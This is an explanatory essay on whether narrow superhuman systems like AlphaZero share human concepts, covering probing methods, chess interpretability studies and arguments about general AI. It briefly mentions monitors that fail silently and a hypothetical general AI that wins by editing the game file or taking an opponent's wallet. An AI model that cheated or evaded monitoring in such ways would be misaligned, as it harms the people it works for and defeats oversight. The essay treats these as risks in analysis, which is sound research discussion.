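# Do Narrow Superhuman AIs Show Whether General AI Will Share Human Concepts?

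## What does it mean for an AI's concepts to diverge from human ones?

Some AI systems outperform every human at one narrow task, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. Researchers have looked inside a few of these systems to find out whether they use the same concepts as human experts. The findings may bear on whether AI systems that surpass people in many fields at once will represent the world with concepts that people share.

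An *ontology* is the set of concepts and objects that a person or an AI uses to represent the world. One system might represent a room as atoms moving through empty space, another as a table, two chairs and a person. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives examples like these and adds that an agent need not have exactly one ontology, since humans don't either. A physicist, for example, can think of toast as atoms or as food. A *concept* is a single item in an ontology, like "chair", which groups some objects together and excludes others. *Ontology divergence* is a mismatch between an AI's concepts and human ones. The term covers at least five different kinds of mismatch, and evidence about one kind may not apply to another.

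Differences in concepts matter in practice because people use their own concepts to state goals for an AI and to check its work. The essay's example is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips in the world. Such a machine has to represent paperclips, whatever else it represents. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue more generally that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyses the problem formally for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does. These inferences can be systematically wrong if the method ignores differences in concepts. Suppose a woman walks the long way round a frozen lake because it has never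 occurred to her that she could walk on ice. A machine that counts the ice as a path will infer that she likes the long way. Checking an AI's work is difficult for a similar reason. An auditor who inspects a system's internals looks for things she has names for. If the system's decisions depend on quantities without names, she may have to rely on the system's own account of them, which could mislead her.

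### Narrow systems, general systems and closed domains

A *narrow superhuman system* is an AI that outperforms the best humans at one bounded task and can do little else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classes Deep Blue and AlphaFold as superhuman. Deep Blue is the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists. A *general system* works across many different fields, including ones nobody specifically trained it for. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines general-purpose AI similarly. A familiar example is a chatbot built on a large language model, which can debug a program and then explain a tax form.

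This contrast involves two separate measurements. *Skill* is how well a system does one task, and *breadth* is how many unlike tasks it can do. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a scale that rates a system's skill against people's: "competent" if it outperforms more than half of them, "expert" above 90%, "virtuoso" above 99%, and "superhuman" if it outperforms them all. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, is superhuman at Go on that scale but has almost no breadth, because it is not even competent at anything else.

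Chess and Go are also *closed domains*, meaning tasks whose possible states, rules and goal are fixed in advance. In chess, the rules determine which positions can arise, which moves are legal and what counts as winning. Nursing a patient is not a closed domain, because nobody could list every state the patient might be in or say exactly what would count as having finished.

### Layers, activations and probes

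Much of the evidence from games concerns AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by *self-play*, meaning that it learned from games against itself, without any human games. The network starts with random settings. The system plays a batch of games against itself, choosing moves by searching through possible continuations. Training then adjusts the settings so that the network better predicts the moves the search favoured and the results of the games, and the system uses the adjusted network to play the next batch.

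McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe what happens to a position inside the network. The board arrives as a stack of 8-by-8 grids of numbers. One grid has a 1 wherever the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else, another does the same for the opponent's knights, and so on. This is the *input representation*, the form in which the task reaches the AI. Twenty-one grids are enough to capture the complete state of a game, castling rights and move counters included, which gives some idea of how closed the domain is. (AlphaZero normally receives the seven preceding positions as well, which helps slightly.)

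The grids then pass through 20 layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, combines those for neighbouring squares using weights set during training, adds the results to the numbers it took in, and replaces any negative total with zero. Each layer outputs 16,384 numbers, called its *activations*. Two further short computations turn the last layer's activations into a score for the position, which estimates how the game will end, and a probability for each possible next move.

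None of those 16,384 numbers is labeled. To look for a human concept among them, researchers need a version of the concept that a computer can calculate. McGrath and colleagues accept any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple example is "has both bishops", which is either 1 or 0. For king safety, they use a more complicated function from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates positions with a hand-written formula. This function depends, among other things, on the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king and on how many pawns are near it, with a penalty if the king is on a side of the board that has no pawns.

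A *linear probe* is a simple weighted sum fitted to a network's activations to test whether a given concept can be read off them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool. For king safety at one layer of AlphaZero it has the form

estimated king safety = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

where the z's are the layer's activations for a position, and the weights w and the constant b stay the same for every position. For concepts of this graded sort, McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushes the probe to rely on few activations. They then scored the probe on 30,000 positions that had played no part in the fitting. A score of 1 means that the sum predicts the concept perfectly, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average every time. As controls,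 they fitted probes to the raw input, to see what the network's own computation adds, and fitted others to random numbers in place of a concept.

The probe has to be simple, because a sufficiently elaborate one could compute king safety itself, and its success would then be little evidence that the AI represents the concept.

A perfect probe score shows that a concept can be read off a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple example. A tiny network takes in three numbers and computes three intermediate values: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. It then multiplies these values by 0, 1 and 0 and adds up the results. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first intermediate value recovers the sum of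 the first two numbers perfectly for every input, but deleting that value would never change the output.

### Five kinds of divergence

With these tools the five things that "divergence" can mean come apart.

1. *Missing concept*: researchers cannot find a human concept in the network.
2. *Unused concept*: the human concept is present, but the network's output does not depend on it.
3. *Off-distribution mismatch*: the network's concept matches the human one on familiar cases and parts from it on unfamiliar ones.
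4. *Extra concept*: the system has a concept that humans lack.
5. *Unteachable concept*: the system has an extra concept that humans cannot learn.

King safety would be a missing concept if no simple probe could recover it from any layer of the network. The probe has to be simple because king safety is a function of the board, which is the network's input, so in one sense the information is there from the start. McGrath and colleagues make a comparison with an encrypted image, which contains exactly as much information as the original but is far harder to make sense of. The layers can put king safety into a form that a simple probe can read, but a low probe score is only weak evidence that they have not. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, warn against inferring from low probe accuracy that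 a network does not encode a property, because the probe may not be expressive enough. Stockfish's formula is also only one engine's version of king safety, and no grandmaster's judgement coincides with it, so a probe trained to predict it might fail on a network whose assessment of danger is closer to a grandmaster's.

Now suppose the probe succeeds. King safety could still be an unused concept, a leftover from earlier calculation like the first intermediate value in the tiny network, while the choice of move rests on something else. To find out, researchers have to interfere with the network. One method, *amnesic probing*, removes from the activations whatever lies along the probe's direction. It replaces the list of activations z with

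z − (z·w / ‖w‖²) w

where w is the list of the probe's weights, z·w is the weighted sum and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. After this the probe gives the same reading for every position, and the researchers see whether the network plays worse. Another method, *activation patching*, would take a position with an exposed king and one with a secure king, copy the king-safety component of the activations from the first into the second, and see whether the network's score for the second position falls. Removal tests whether the behaviour suffers without the information; patching tests whether supplying it is enough to shift the behaviour.

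Both methods have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues note that if play stays as strong as before, the network may hold the same information in a second place. McGrath and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that activations altered by hand may be so unlike normal ones that the later layers produce nonsense. Changing the board instead of the activations doesn't isolate a single concept. For example, moving the pawns away from a king makes it less safe, but it also changes the pawn structure and the mobility of the pieces. The study by McGrath and colleagues didn't include such interventions. It found that king safety helps to predict AlphaZero's score for a position, but that is again a correlation.

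A case is *off-distribution* when it is unlike the cases in a system's training. Suppose a network computes something cruder than king safety, such as the number of friendly pawns in front of the king. Kings behind their pawns tend to be safer in ordinary games, so a probe for king safety might score quite well. Testing it on new positions from ordinary games would not expose the mismatch, because pawn count and king safety are correlated there too. The two differ in an off-distribution case such as a composed problem with four enemy queens, where the pawns are all at home but the king is about to be mated. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their own probes' scores alone whether a probe has found a concept or something correlated with it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adds that people who fit a probe for a concept they chose are prone to confirmation bias and may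 be too sure that the probe has captured it. Such a mismatch may also cause failures with no outward sign. Barez and colleagues describe monitoring systems that could miss dangerous activity because the internal feature they watch has stopped tracking the concept, without any error being reported.

Extra concepts require a different kind of search from probing. As *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes probing, someone has to label each position with the right value of the concept, and nobody can do this for a concept that nobody has. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes two overlapping sets, H for what humans represent and M for what the machine represents. King safety, if AlphaZero represents it, is in the overlap, while an extra concept is in M − H, the part of M outside H. For example, an extra concept might combine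 the danger to the king with the time the defending pieces need to regroup on the other side of the board, and predict results better than king safety does, though no chess book has a name for it. Schut and colleagues look for new connections between existing concepts as well as for new concepts. Instead of using labels, they contrast the line of play that AlphaZero prefers in a position with lines that it rejects, and search the activations for a direction that separates the two. A network can have an extra concept without losing the shared one. It could represent king safety, use it, agree with human players about it everywhere, and also represent the richer quantity.

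Whether people could learn that richer quantity depends partly on what counts as a concept. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", something useful for solving a task with the irrelevant information stripped away. They test for a concept by measuring how often a learner finds the right move in positions that call for it, showing the learner examples, and measuring again on new positions. By this test, a candidate that no learner could pick up would not qualify as a concept, and they first screen candidates by trying to teach them to another neural network. An unteachable concept would then be one that a second network can learn from examples but a person cannot.

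It is hard to establish whether humans can learn an AI's concept. If grandmasters improve after studying the examples, that is some evidence they have learned the concept. If they don't improve, the examples may have been poor or the time too short. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a present-day physicist who travels to the year 500 with electronics and struggles to explain how they work. The listeners would probably not have understood, yet people did eventually learn the physics. A claim that humans cannot learn a concept therefore has to specify which humans and how long they have to try. A club player might never understand a notion of king safety that a former world champion learns from a few diagrams.

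## How is the argument from narrow to general AI supposed to work?

Suppose that AlphaZero does represent king safety and many other concepts from chess books. This is a fact about one chess program, and nothing follows from it about general systems without further premises. The people who draw the inference rarely spell these out, but a full version needs something like the following:

1. AlphaZero, a narrow superhuman system, represents many of the concepts that human experts use for the same task.
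2. It has them because they are useful for the task, and not because people supplied them.
3. Whatever makes human concepts useful in chess also makes them useful in the other fields where a general system will work.
4. So a superhuman general system will probably represent those fields in concepts that people share.

On a weak reading of the conclusion, a general system will lack few human concepts. A strong reading adds that it will have few concepts humans lack, so people will be able to follow most of what it does. Evidence for the weak reading needn't support the strong one, because a network can have concepts humans lack and still have the human ones.

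### The case for the inference

McGrath and colleagues give a version of the argument when they explain why they studied AlphaZero. Researchers had already found human concepts in several other networks. One image classifier, for example, has single neurons that respond to snow or to mountain tops. But these findings might not generalise, for two reasons. The networks had learned only from data that people produced, and people had also chosen the classifiers' categories. And none of the networks outperformed humans, so perhaps they were simple enough to be easy to interpret. Neither reason applies to AlphaZero, which learned without human games and plays better than any human. If human concepts turn up even there, McGrath and colleagues write, "it is likely we will find them elsewhere".

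This is an argument from a hard case to easier ones, and it works only if the case is hard in every respect that matters. AlphaZero is a hard case in that it learned without human games and plays better than people. It may be an easy case in other respects, since chess has fixed rules and AlphaZero does nothing else. McGrath and colleagues use "elsewhere" to mean other capable deep learning systems, and they make no claim about systems that surpass people in most fields.

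Even for skill, AlphaZero is a less demanding test than it looks. Its superhuman results come from a network combined with a search through possible continuations, and the probes examine only the network. If much of the superiority comes from the search, the part of the system with human concepts may not be the part that makes it superhuman. Similarly, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that Stockfish, another engine, doesn't understand chess better than all humans in all situations, even though its rating of 3700 is over 800 points above the human record. It can win almost every game without that understanding. Chess engines may therefore be a poor guide to a general system that outperforms scientists because it has better concepts than they do, and not because it tries more options.

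The premise that chess resembles other fields also needs support, which the *natural abstraction hypothesis* would provide. This is the claim that many kinds of minds learning about the same world arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. If it is true, even a learner very unlike us should end up with concepts such as "tree" or "temperature", because the world itself leads learners to them. AlphaZero provides an unusually clean test because human players and the network learned the same game by quite different routes. If they arrived at the same concepts, a likely explanation is that the game leads learners to those concepts. But chess is a very small world, so a believer in the hypothesis still has to argue that cell biology or economics leads learners to particular concepts as strongly as chess does.

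Ted Sanders, then a research engineer at OpenAI, extends the argument to general AI in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (2023). He uses chess programs as a preview of what a superhuman general system would be like. (ANI and AGI stand for artificial narrow intelligence and artificial general intelligence.) The post is adapted from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which estimates a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

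Sanders would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won a single game. But he is impressed by how familiar its chess is. It rediscovered openings that people have played for hundreds of years. Experts can usually list the pros and cons that make its move a candidate, even if they can't say why it is better than the next candidate. Players learned a few things from it, such as pushing the h-pawn a little more often, but otherwise human chess stayed much the same. Sanders compares this with the shape of the Earth, which Greek philosophers thought was a sphere. Newton's ellipsoid refined their concept without replacing it. Sanders expects something similar from a general system. If people asked it to increase paperclip production, he thinks it would probably recommend good equipment, economies of scale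 and factories near their raw materials.

Some of this evidence is about power, not concepts. For example, Sanders estimates that a grandmaster would reliably beat AlphaZero if it started without its queen. That may be right, but a program could lose such a game whatever concepts it had. The openings and the comprehensible moves are more relevant, although two players can choose the same move for different reasons. Sanders also concedes that the network's internals contain "many more incomprehensible quantities" besides the human ones. This is a serious problem for the strong reading of the conclusion, though not for the weak one, because some of those quantities may be extra concepts. Others may be fragments of a calculation that mean little by themselves. The comparison with the Greeks is also selective. Chemists abandoned the concept of phlogiston, the substance that burning things were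 once supposed to release, instead of refining it.

### The case against

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments on Sanders's post that chess is too simple to be a good preview. He argued that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in domains that are complicated and poorly understood. A superintelligence couldn't beat a short computer program at tic-tac-toe, but present-day Russia could conquer the whole 11th-century world, even though people then and now belong to the same species. Yudkowsky placed chess between these two cases, closer to tic-tac-toe. Another commenter replied that intelligence might hit diminishing returns sooner in a complicated domain, and that Russia would win mostly because of its industry and resources. The commenter found it much less obvious that 200 people with modern knowledge and no equipment could conquer anyone.

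Yudkowsky and his critic are arguing about who would win, but a similar point applies to concepts. People already understand tic-tac-toe completely, so no extra concept would be useful there, but a richer domain leaves more room for one.

Go gives some support to this. Another commenter on Sanders's post pointed out that the best Go programs play openings that people considered bad in 2015, such as an early invasion of the corner at the "3-3 point", and that human players have since adopted them. The commenter suggested ordering tic-tac-toe, chess and Go by how rich their strategies are and extrapolating, which leads to a different conclusion from Sanders's. Three hand-picked games are a weak basis for a trend, but they show that Sanders's conclusion depends heavily on the choice of chess. If the new openings reflect new concepts, Go is evidence that a narrow system can have concepts people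 lacked, but not that people can't learn them, since human players took up the openings.

A more radical objection came up in the discussion of Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), which argues that current research won't produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. One commenter argued that narrow intelligence is a different kind of thing from general intelligence, not a part of it. On this view, a collection of narrow programs, with one like Stockfish for cooking and another for navigation, would not be a general superintelligence. Stockfish can't edit the file that records the position or take its opponent's wallet, but a general system told to win from a hopeless position might cheat in a way that nobody had foreseen. The commenter accepted narrow systems as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, but not as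 representative of it.

This objection is also about behaviour, but it has a consequence for concepts. A system that wins by editing the file must represent the file, and perhaps also the program that reads it and the person who set the task. AlphaZero represents none of these, so we can't learn from its internals whether a general system would represent them as people do. However, two systems that differ in kind may still share some concepts. A general system that plays by the rules still has to judge whether its king is in danger, and we can still learn about concepts like that one from AlphaZero.

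In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also reject the picture of AI advancing from narrow to general to superhuman, but for a different reason from the commenter's. They see no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are a great many possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them would be arbitrary, no single scale can rank a chess program, an octopus and a person. On their view, nobody can extrapolate from AlphaZero to general superintelligence, because the two aren't points on the same line. They conclude that researchers shouldn't generalise from a test of one capacity to a system's overall capacities.

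Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which is superhuman at some tasks, poor at others, and prone to mistakes that few humans would make. An intelligence is *outwardly familiar* if it acts as we do, and *inwardly familiar* if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. It can be outwardly familiar without being inwardly familiar, much as flight evolved separately in different lineages with different anatomy. In one of their examples, an image classifier may label ordinary photographs as people would, but someone can make it mislabel a photograph by altering the image in ways that the eye can't detect. They favour the explanation that the classifier is responding consistently to features of the image that people don't see. This would be an off-distribution mismatch caused by extra concepts.

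The distinction between outward and inward familiarity weakens much of Sanders's evidence, since openings and comprehensible moves show only outward familiarity. Probing does examine the network's internals, but recovering king safety with a probe doesn't show that the network computes it as a person would. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be strange largely because its architecture, environment and goals are so unlike ours. AlphaZero differs from us in all three, and McGrath and colleagues still found many human concepts in it. So in chess, unfamiliar architecture was a poor basis for predicting that human concepts would be missing. The warning against generalising from one test is about capacities, and two systems with very different capacities can still share a concept such as that of a chair.

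### Three doubts about the analogy

Three more specific doubts remain, and research can do more to settle them than to settle whether narrow and general intelligence differ in kind.

Chess is a closed domain, and perhaps its rules leave so few good ways of thinking about a position that any strong player ends up with something like the concept of king safety. An open field such as medicine may allow many good ways of dividing up the same facts.

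Some of AlphaZero's resemblance to human players may also come from its inputs rather than from the game. People designed the grids that present the board to it, and each type of piece has its own grid, so the network never had to discover that a pawn and a knight are different kinds of thing.

It remains unclear how breadth would affect whether an AI shares human concepts. A system that works in many fields might form concepts that no human specialist has ever needed, such as ones that apply to both chemistry and shipping. Greater breadth could also make an AI's concepts more like human ones, if the concepts useful in many fields are mostly ones that people already have. AlphaZero can't settle this question because it has almost no breadth, despite its great skill.

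### How far should the evidence move a belief?

Even if all three doubts have some force, the findings from chess could still be worth something. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much. Let S be the claim that general AI will share our concepts, and F the result that researchers find human concepts in AlphaZero. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that F has a probability of 0.9 if S is true and 0.6 if S is false, and that someone starts out 50% confident in S. After the finding, her confidence should be

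P(S given F) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

If researchers had looked and found nothing, it should have been

P(S given not F) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2

It may be easier to picture 200 equally likely futures, half of them with shared concepts:

| | Human concepts found in AlphaZero | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| General AI will share our concepts | 90 | 10 |
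| General AI will not share them | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 |

The finding leaves 150 possible futures, and general AI shares our concepts in 90 of them, or 60%. A failure would have left 50 possible futures, and general AI shares our concepts in only 10 of those, or 20%.

So success raises her confidence by 10 points, while failure would have lowered it by 30. Success has the smaller effect because she already thought it 75% likely. The average of her two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal her confidence beforehand: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. If the average came to anything else, she would have a reason to change her mind before seeing the result. Since she thought success three times as likely as failure, it can raise her confidence only a third as much as failure would lower it.

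The asymmetry reverses if success was the less likely result. McGrath and colleagues mention a common belief that machine learning systems learn opaque representations which have little in common with human understanding. Someone who held this belief might have given F a probability of only 0.4 if S is true and 0.1 if it is false. The finding would then raise her probability for S from 0.5 to 0.8, and a failure would lower it only to 0.4. But a surprising finding shouldn't change her probability for S at all if she thought it equally unlikely whether or not general AI will share our concepts.

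Unreliable methods can also reverse the asymmetry. Suppose the original numbers are the probabilities that AlphaZero really contains human concepts, and that researchers miss those concepts half the time when they are present. The probabilities of a finding fall to 0.45 and 0.3. A finding still raises the belief to 60%, because the ratio between the two probabilities hasn't changed. But a failure now lowers it only to 44%, because researchers might well have missed concepts that were there.

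Most of the dispute about the analogy is about the 0.6, the probability of finding human concepts in AlphaZero even if general AI won't share them. If closed rules or human-designed inputs would produce human concepts in any strong chess network, that number should be higher. At 0.9, it would equal the probability of finding them if general AI will share human concepts, and the finding wouldn't be evidence either way. The doubt about breadth is also a reason for a higher number, because it describes how a one-task system could have familiar concepts while a general system does not.

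The number also depends on which kind of divergence is at issue. On the strong reading of "share", general AI has few extra concepts as well as few missing ones. The finding is then almost as likely if S is false as if it is true, because a system with thousands of extra concepts could have the human ones too. If the probability of the finding when S is false is 0.85 instead of 0.6, a 50% belief in S rises only to about 51%. Someone who cares about extra concepts would learn more from a search for them.

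Similar findings also may not be independent evidence. McGrath and colleagues mention a contemporary study of AlphaZero's concepts in another board game, Hex. If finding human concepts there were independent evidence as strong as the chess finding, the two together would raise the belief from 50% to about 69%. But Hex is also a closed game. If closed rules explain the human concepts in the chess network, they probably explain any in the Hex network too, and the second finding adds little to the first. A better test would be a narrow system that worked in an open domain, or from inputs that people hadn't already divided into human categories.

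## Does AlphaZero represent human chess concepts?

McGrath and colleagues decoded many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, some accurately and a few hardly at all. The argument from narrow to general AI starts from this result. A later study of another chess network concluded, more pessimistically, that human concepts fade in the deeper layers and that better play makes a network's concepts less human-like.

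### What the probes looked for

Stockfish 8 scores a position by combining separate terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space, passed pawns and other features. McGrath and colleagues treated each term, and the total score, as a concept. They also wrote 116 concepts of their own, most of them narrower, such as whether a knight is attacking two more valuable pieces at once, whether the opponent is threatening mate in one, and how many pawns have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file.

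The positions came from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, an archive of games between people. If c is a concept's true value in a position and g is the probe's estimate, fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

average of (g − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄| + |b|)

The first part is the probe's error, and the second is the penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. For yes-or-no concepts, the method is the same except that a function turns the weighted sum into a probability.

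The score for a graded concept is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value and the sums run over the 30,000 test positions. Suppose there were only four positions, with true scores of −2, 0, 0 and +2 pawns. Guessing the average, 0, every time gives squared errors that add up to 8. A probe that estimates −1, 0, 0 and +1 has squared errors that add up to 2, so its r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. This probe knows which side is better in each position, but it halves both advantages. An r² of 0.75 is therefore high and still leaves room for real disagreement. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

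McGrath and colleagues repeated this at every layer and for many snapshots from a training run of a million steps. The untrained snapshot is a useful baseline, alongside the raw board and the random targets, because even an untrained network represents the board with many more numbers than the raw input does. That could make a concept easier to read without the network having learned anything.

### What they found

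Probes for Stockfish's total score did very badly early in training but began to improve after about 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, their r² was above 0.75 after ten layers, although AlphaZero had never had access to Stockfish or human games. Probes for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps. Probes also did well at detecting whether the player could capture the opponent's queen, and whether the opponent could give mate if it were the opponent's turn. The second result suggests that the network computes some of what the opponent might do next.

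In a trained network, the typical concept becomes easier to read over about the first ten layers and then levels off. The rise is gradual partly because of the network's design. Each layer combines neighbouring squares, so it takes several layers to connect a bishop in one corner with a queen in the opposite corner.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own score for a position from human concepts. When they used only the number of each type of piece, the weights settled close to the values beginners learn, such as five pawns for a rook, after 128,000 training steps. Material was a good predictor early in training, while king safety and mobility became important mainly from 32,000 steps onward.

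Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, inferred a similar order from games between successive snapshots, before he had seen the other results. He thought the 16,000-step version lost to the 32,000-step version because it misjudged material, and that the next improvement was mostly in king safety. This agreement is some evidence, though not causal, that the probes track something that matters for play.

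A second training run from a different random start produced very similar results for the concepts. Openings were less stable. In one position of the Ruy Lopez opening, grandmasters consider bringing out a knight and moving a pawn on the edge of the board about equally good. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs. Two ended up giving the knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move over 85%. Familiar openings, which Sanders used as evidence of human-like chess, may therefore be a poor guide to a network's concepts. The agreement on concepts between runs shows that they weren't an accident of one random start, but it is limited evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis because the runs shared a design, an input format and a training method.

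### What the probes missed

The probe could barely detect some concepts in AlphaZero's activations. Many of these were about pawns, including the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's bishop. AlphaZero may lack these concepts, but McGrath and colleagues suspect that the poor results are partly due to the penalty on the probe's weights. There are more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, so information about them may be spread over more activations than the penalty lets the probe use.

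To illustrate the problem, McGrath and colleagues imagine a network that perfectly represents whether the opponent's queen can be captured, with one activation for each square that turns on when the queen can be captured there. A penalised probe might still keep only the weights for squares where queens are often captured, and miss the rest. They accept that no value of r² between 0 and 1 marks the point at which a concept is definitely present. They put more trust in sharp rises in r², which show that the network has started to compute something relevant.

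McGrath and colleagues examined the positions with the largest 0.05% of errors from the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. In 12 of these positions, the probe's estimate was more favorable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

The likely explanation is how the two engines search. Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to take Black's in return. Stockfish's formula counts the pieces currently on the board, so it gives White a very low score. This doesn't weaken Stockfish's play, because its search continues through a series of captures before it relies on the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to allow for the recapture, as a human player would. In these positions, AlphaZero differs from Stockfish's formula but probably not from people.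 McGrath and colleagues think that such a clear case is exceptional and that many errors are simply failures of the probe. However, they found this case without searching for it, in the first combination of concept, layer and snapshot they tried.

A more general limitation is that all of these scores were measured on positions from human games. McGrath and colleagues had a good reason to use a fixed set of positions. Snapshots from different stages of training play different kinds of games, so keeping the positions the same ensures that any change in a score comes from the network. But people steer towards positions they understand, and human concepts developed to deal with those positions. AlphaZero learned from its own games, which may contain positions that hardly ever arise between people. If its version of king safety differs from ours only in those positions, the reported scores would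 be just as high. This would be like an off-distribution mismatch, except that the positions would be unfamiliar to people rather than to the network.

### A network in which concepts fade

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, did test unusual positions, but on a different network. It is a transformer, the kind of network chatbots use, with 270 million adjustable weights, and it plays at grandmaster level without search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) point out in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that its designers trained it on Stockfish's evaluations. This makes it a less demanding case than AlphaZero, which learned without another engine's evaluations.

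The six concepts were open files and diagonals, knight outposts (protected squares deep in the opponent's half), pawn advances on the queenside, pawn advances on the kingside, control of the centre, and pawn play in the centre. For ordinary chess, Lomasov and colleagues used a published set of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. They also collected 240 positions, 40 for each concept, from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Shuffling makes memorised openings useless, but the same strategic ideas still apply.

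The table gives the accuracy of their most successful type of probe after training on ordinary chess. The probe learns from pairs of positions, one with the concept and one without, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Queenside pawn advances | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Kingside pawn advances | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
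| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

In Lomasov and colleagues' own figures, the loss ranges from about 1 to 12 percentage points across the three types of probe they tried, though they describe it as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts. With so few Chess960 positions, some of the loss could be chance. If a test used the 40 positions for a concept and 40 without it, an accuracy of 72% would have a standard error of 5 percentage points.

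There is probably some off-distribution mismatch, since all 18 comparisons go in the same direction. This is unsurprising, because the network's play falls from grandmaster level to nearly amateur level in Chess960. It is more striking that the probes remain well above chance on positions the network handles so badly.

Lomasov and colleagues' other main result is that their probes were less accurate in deeper layers. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer transformer. In layers 2 and 5, accuracy on ordinary chess was roughly 70–85%, depending on the concept and the probe. By layer 15 it had typically fallen to 50–65%. They take this to mean that the network moves from human-like to "alien" representations, and that as it becomes more capable at chess "it becomes less human-like in its thinking".

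A falling probe score is at most evidence that the human concept is missing at that layer. It can't show that an alien concept has replaced it, because these probes don't test for concepts beyond the human ones.

Even the evidence for missing concepts has gaps. Lomasov and colleagues report no probes on the raw board, so the high scores in early layers might mean only that a knight outpost is fairly easy to detect from the placement of the pieces. In that case, the scores would reflect board information retained in the early layers more than humanlike processing.

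The probes may also have missed information held elsewhere in the network. The transformer represents a position as 79 tokens, which are small pieces of text, and keeps a separate list of 1,024 activations for each. Two of the three types of probe read only the token from which the network estimates how good a move is. In later layers, that token may hold little except what the estimate requires, while information about outposts remains in other tokens. The third type reads all the tokens, and its accuracy also falls in later layers. But it was the least accurate of the three even on ordinary chess, at 57–67%, so its decline is hard to interpret.

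The labels may also be imperfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that probing requires carefully chosen data for well-defined concepts. For example, a position that experts have labeled as having a knight outpost may well also contain an open file, yet it could be used as an example of a position without one.

### Why a concept might fade in late layers

Some concepts also fade in AlphaZero, though not all do. In the trained network, probes for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance terms are most accurate in early layers and much less accurate in later ones. (The imbalance term rewards certain combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops.) McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use the information in a further calculation and then discard it, or may store it in a nonlinear form that a weighted sum can't recover.

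It makes sense for a network that has to produce a move to discard information it has already used. If a threat has already lowered the score of every move that ignores it, the final layers no longer need a separate record of the threat. The evidence on imbalance fits this explanation well. A probe can recover imbalance from early layers but not from the last one, and imbalance contributes almost nothing when McGrath and colleagues predict AlphaZero's score for a position from human concepts.

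In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) show more directly what late layers do. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They replaced each layer's calculation with an approximation in which only a few units, called features, are active at once. To check what a feature responds to, they wrote a rule about chess and counted how often the feature and the rule agreed.

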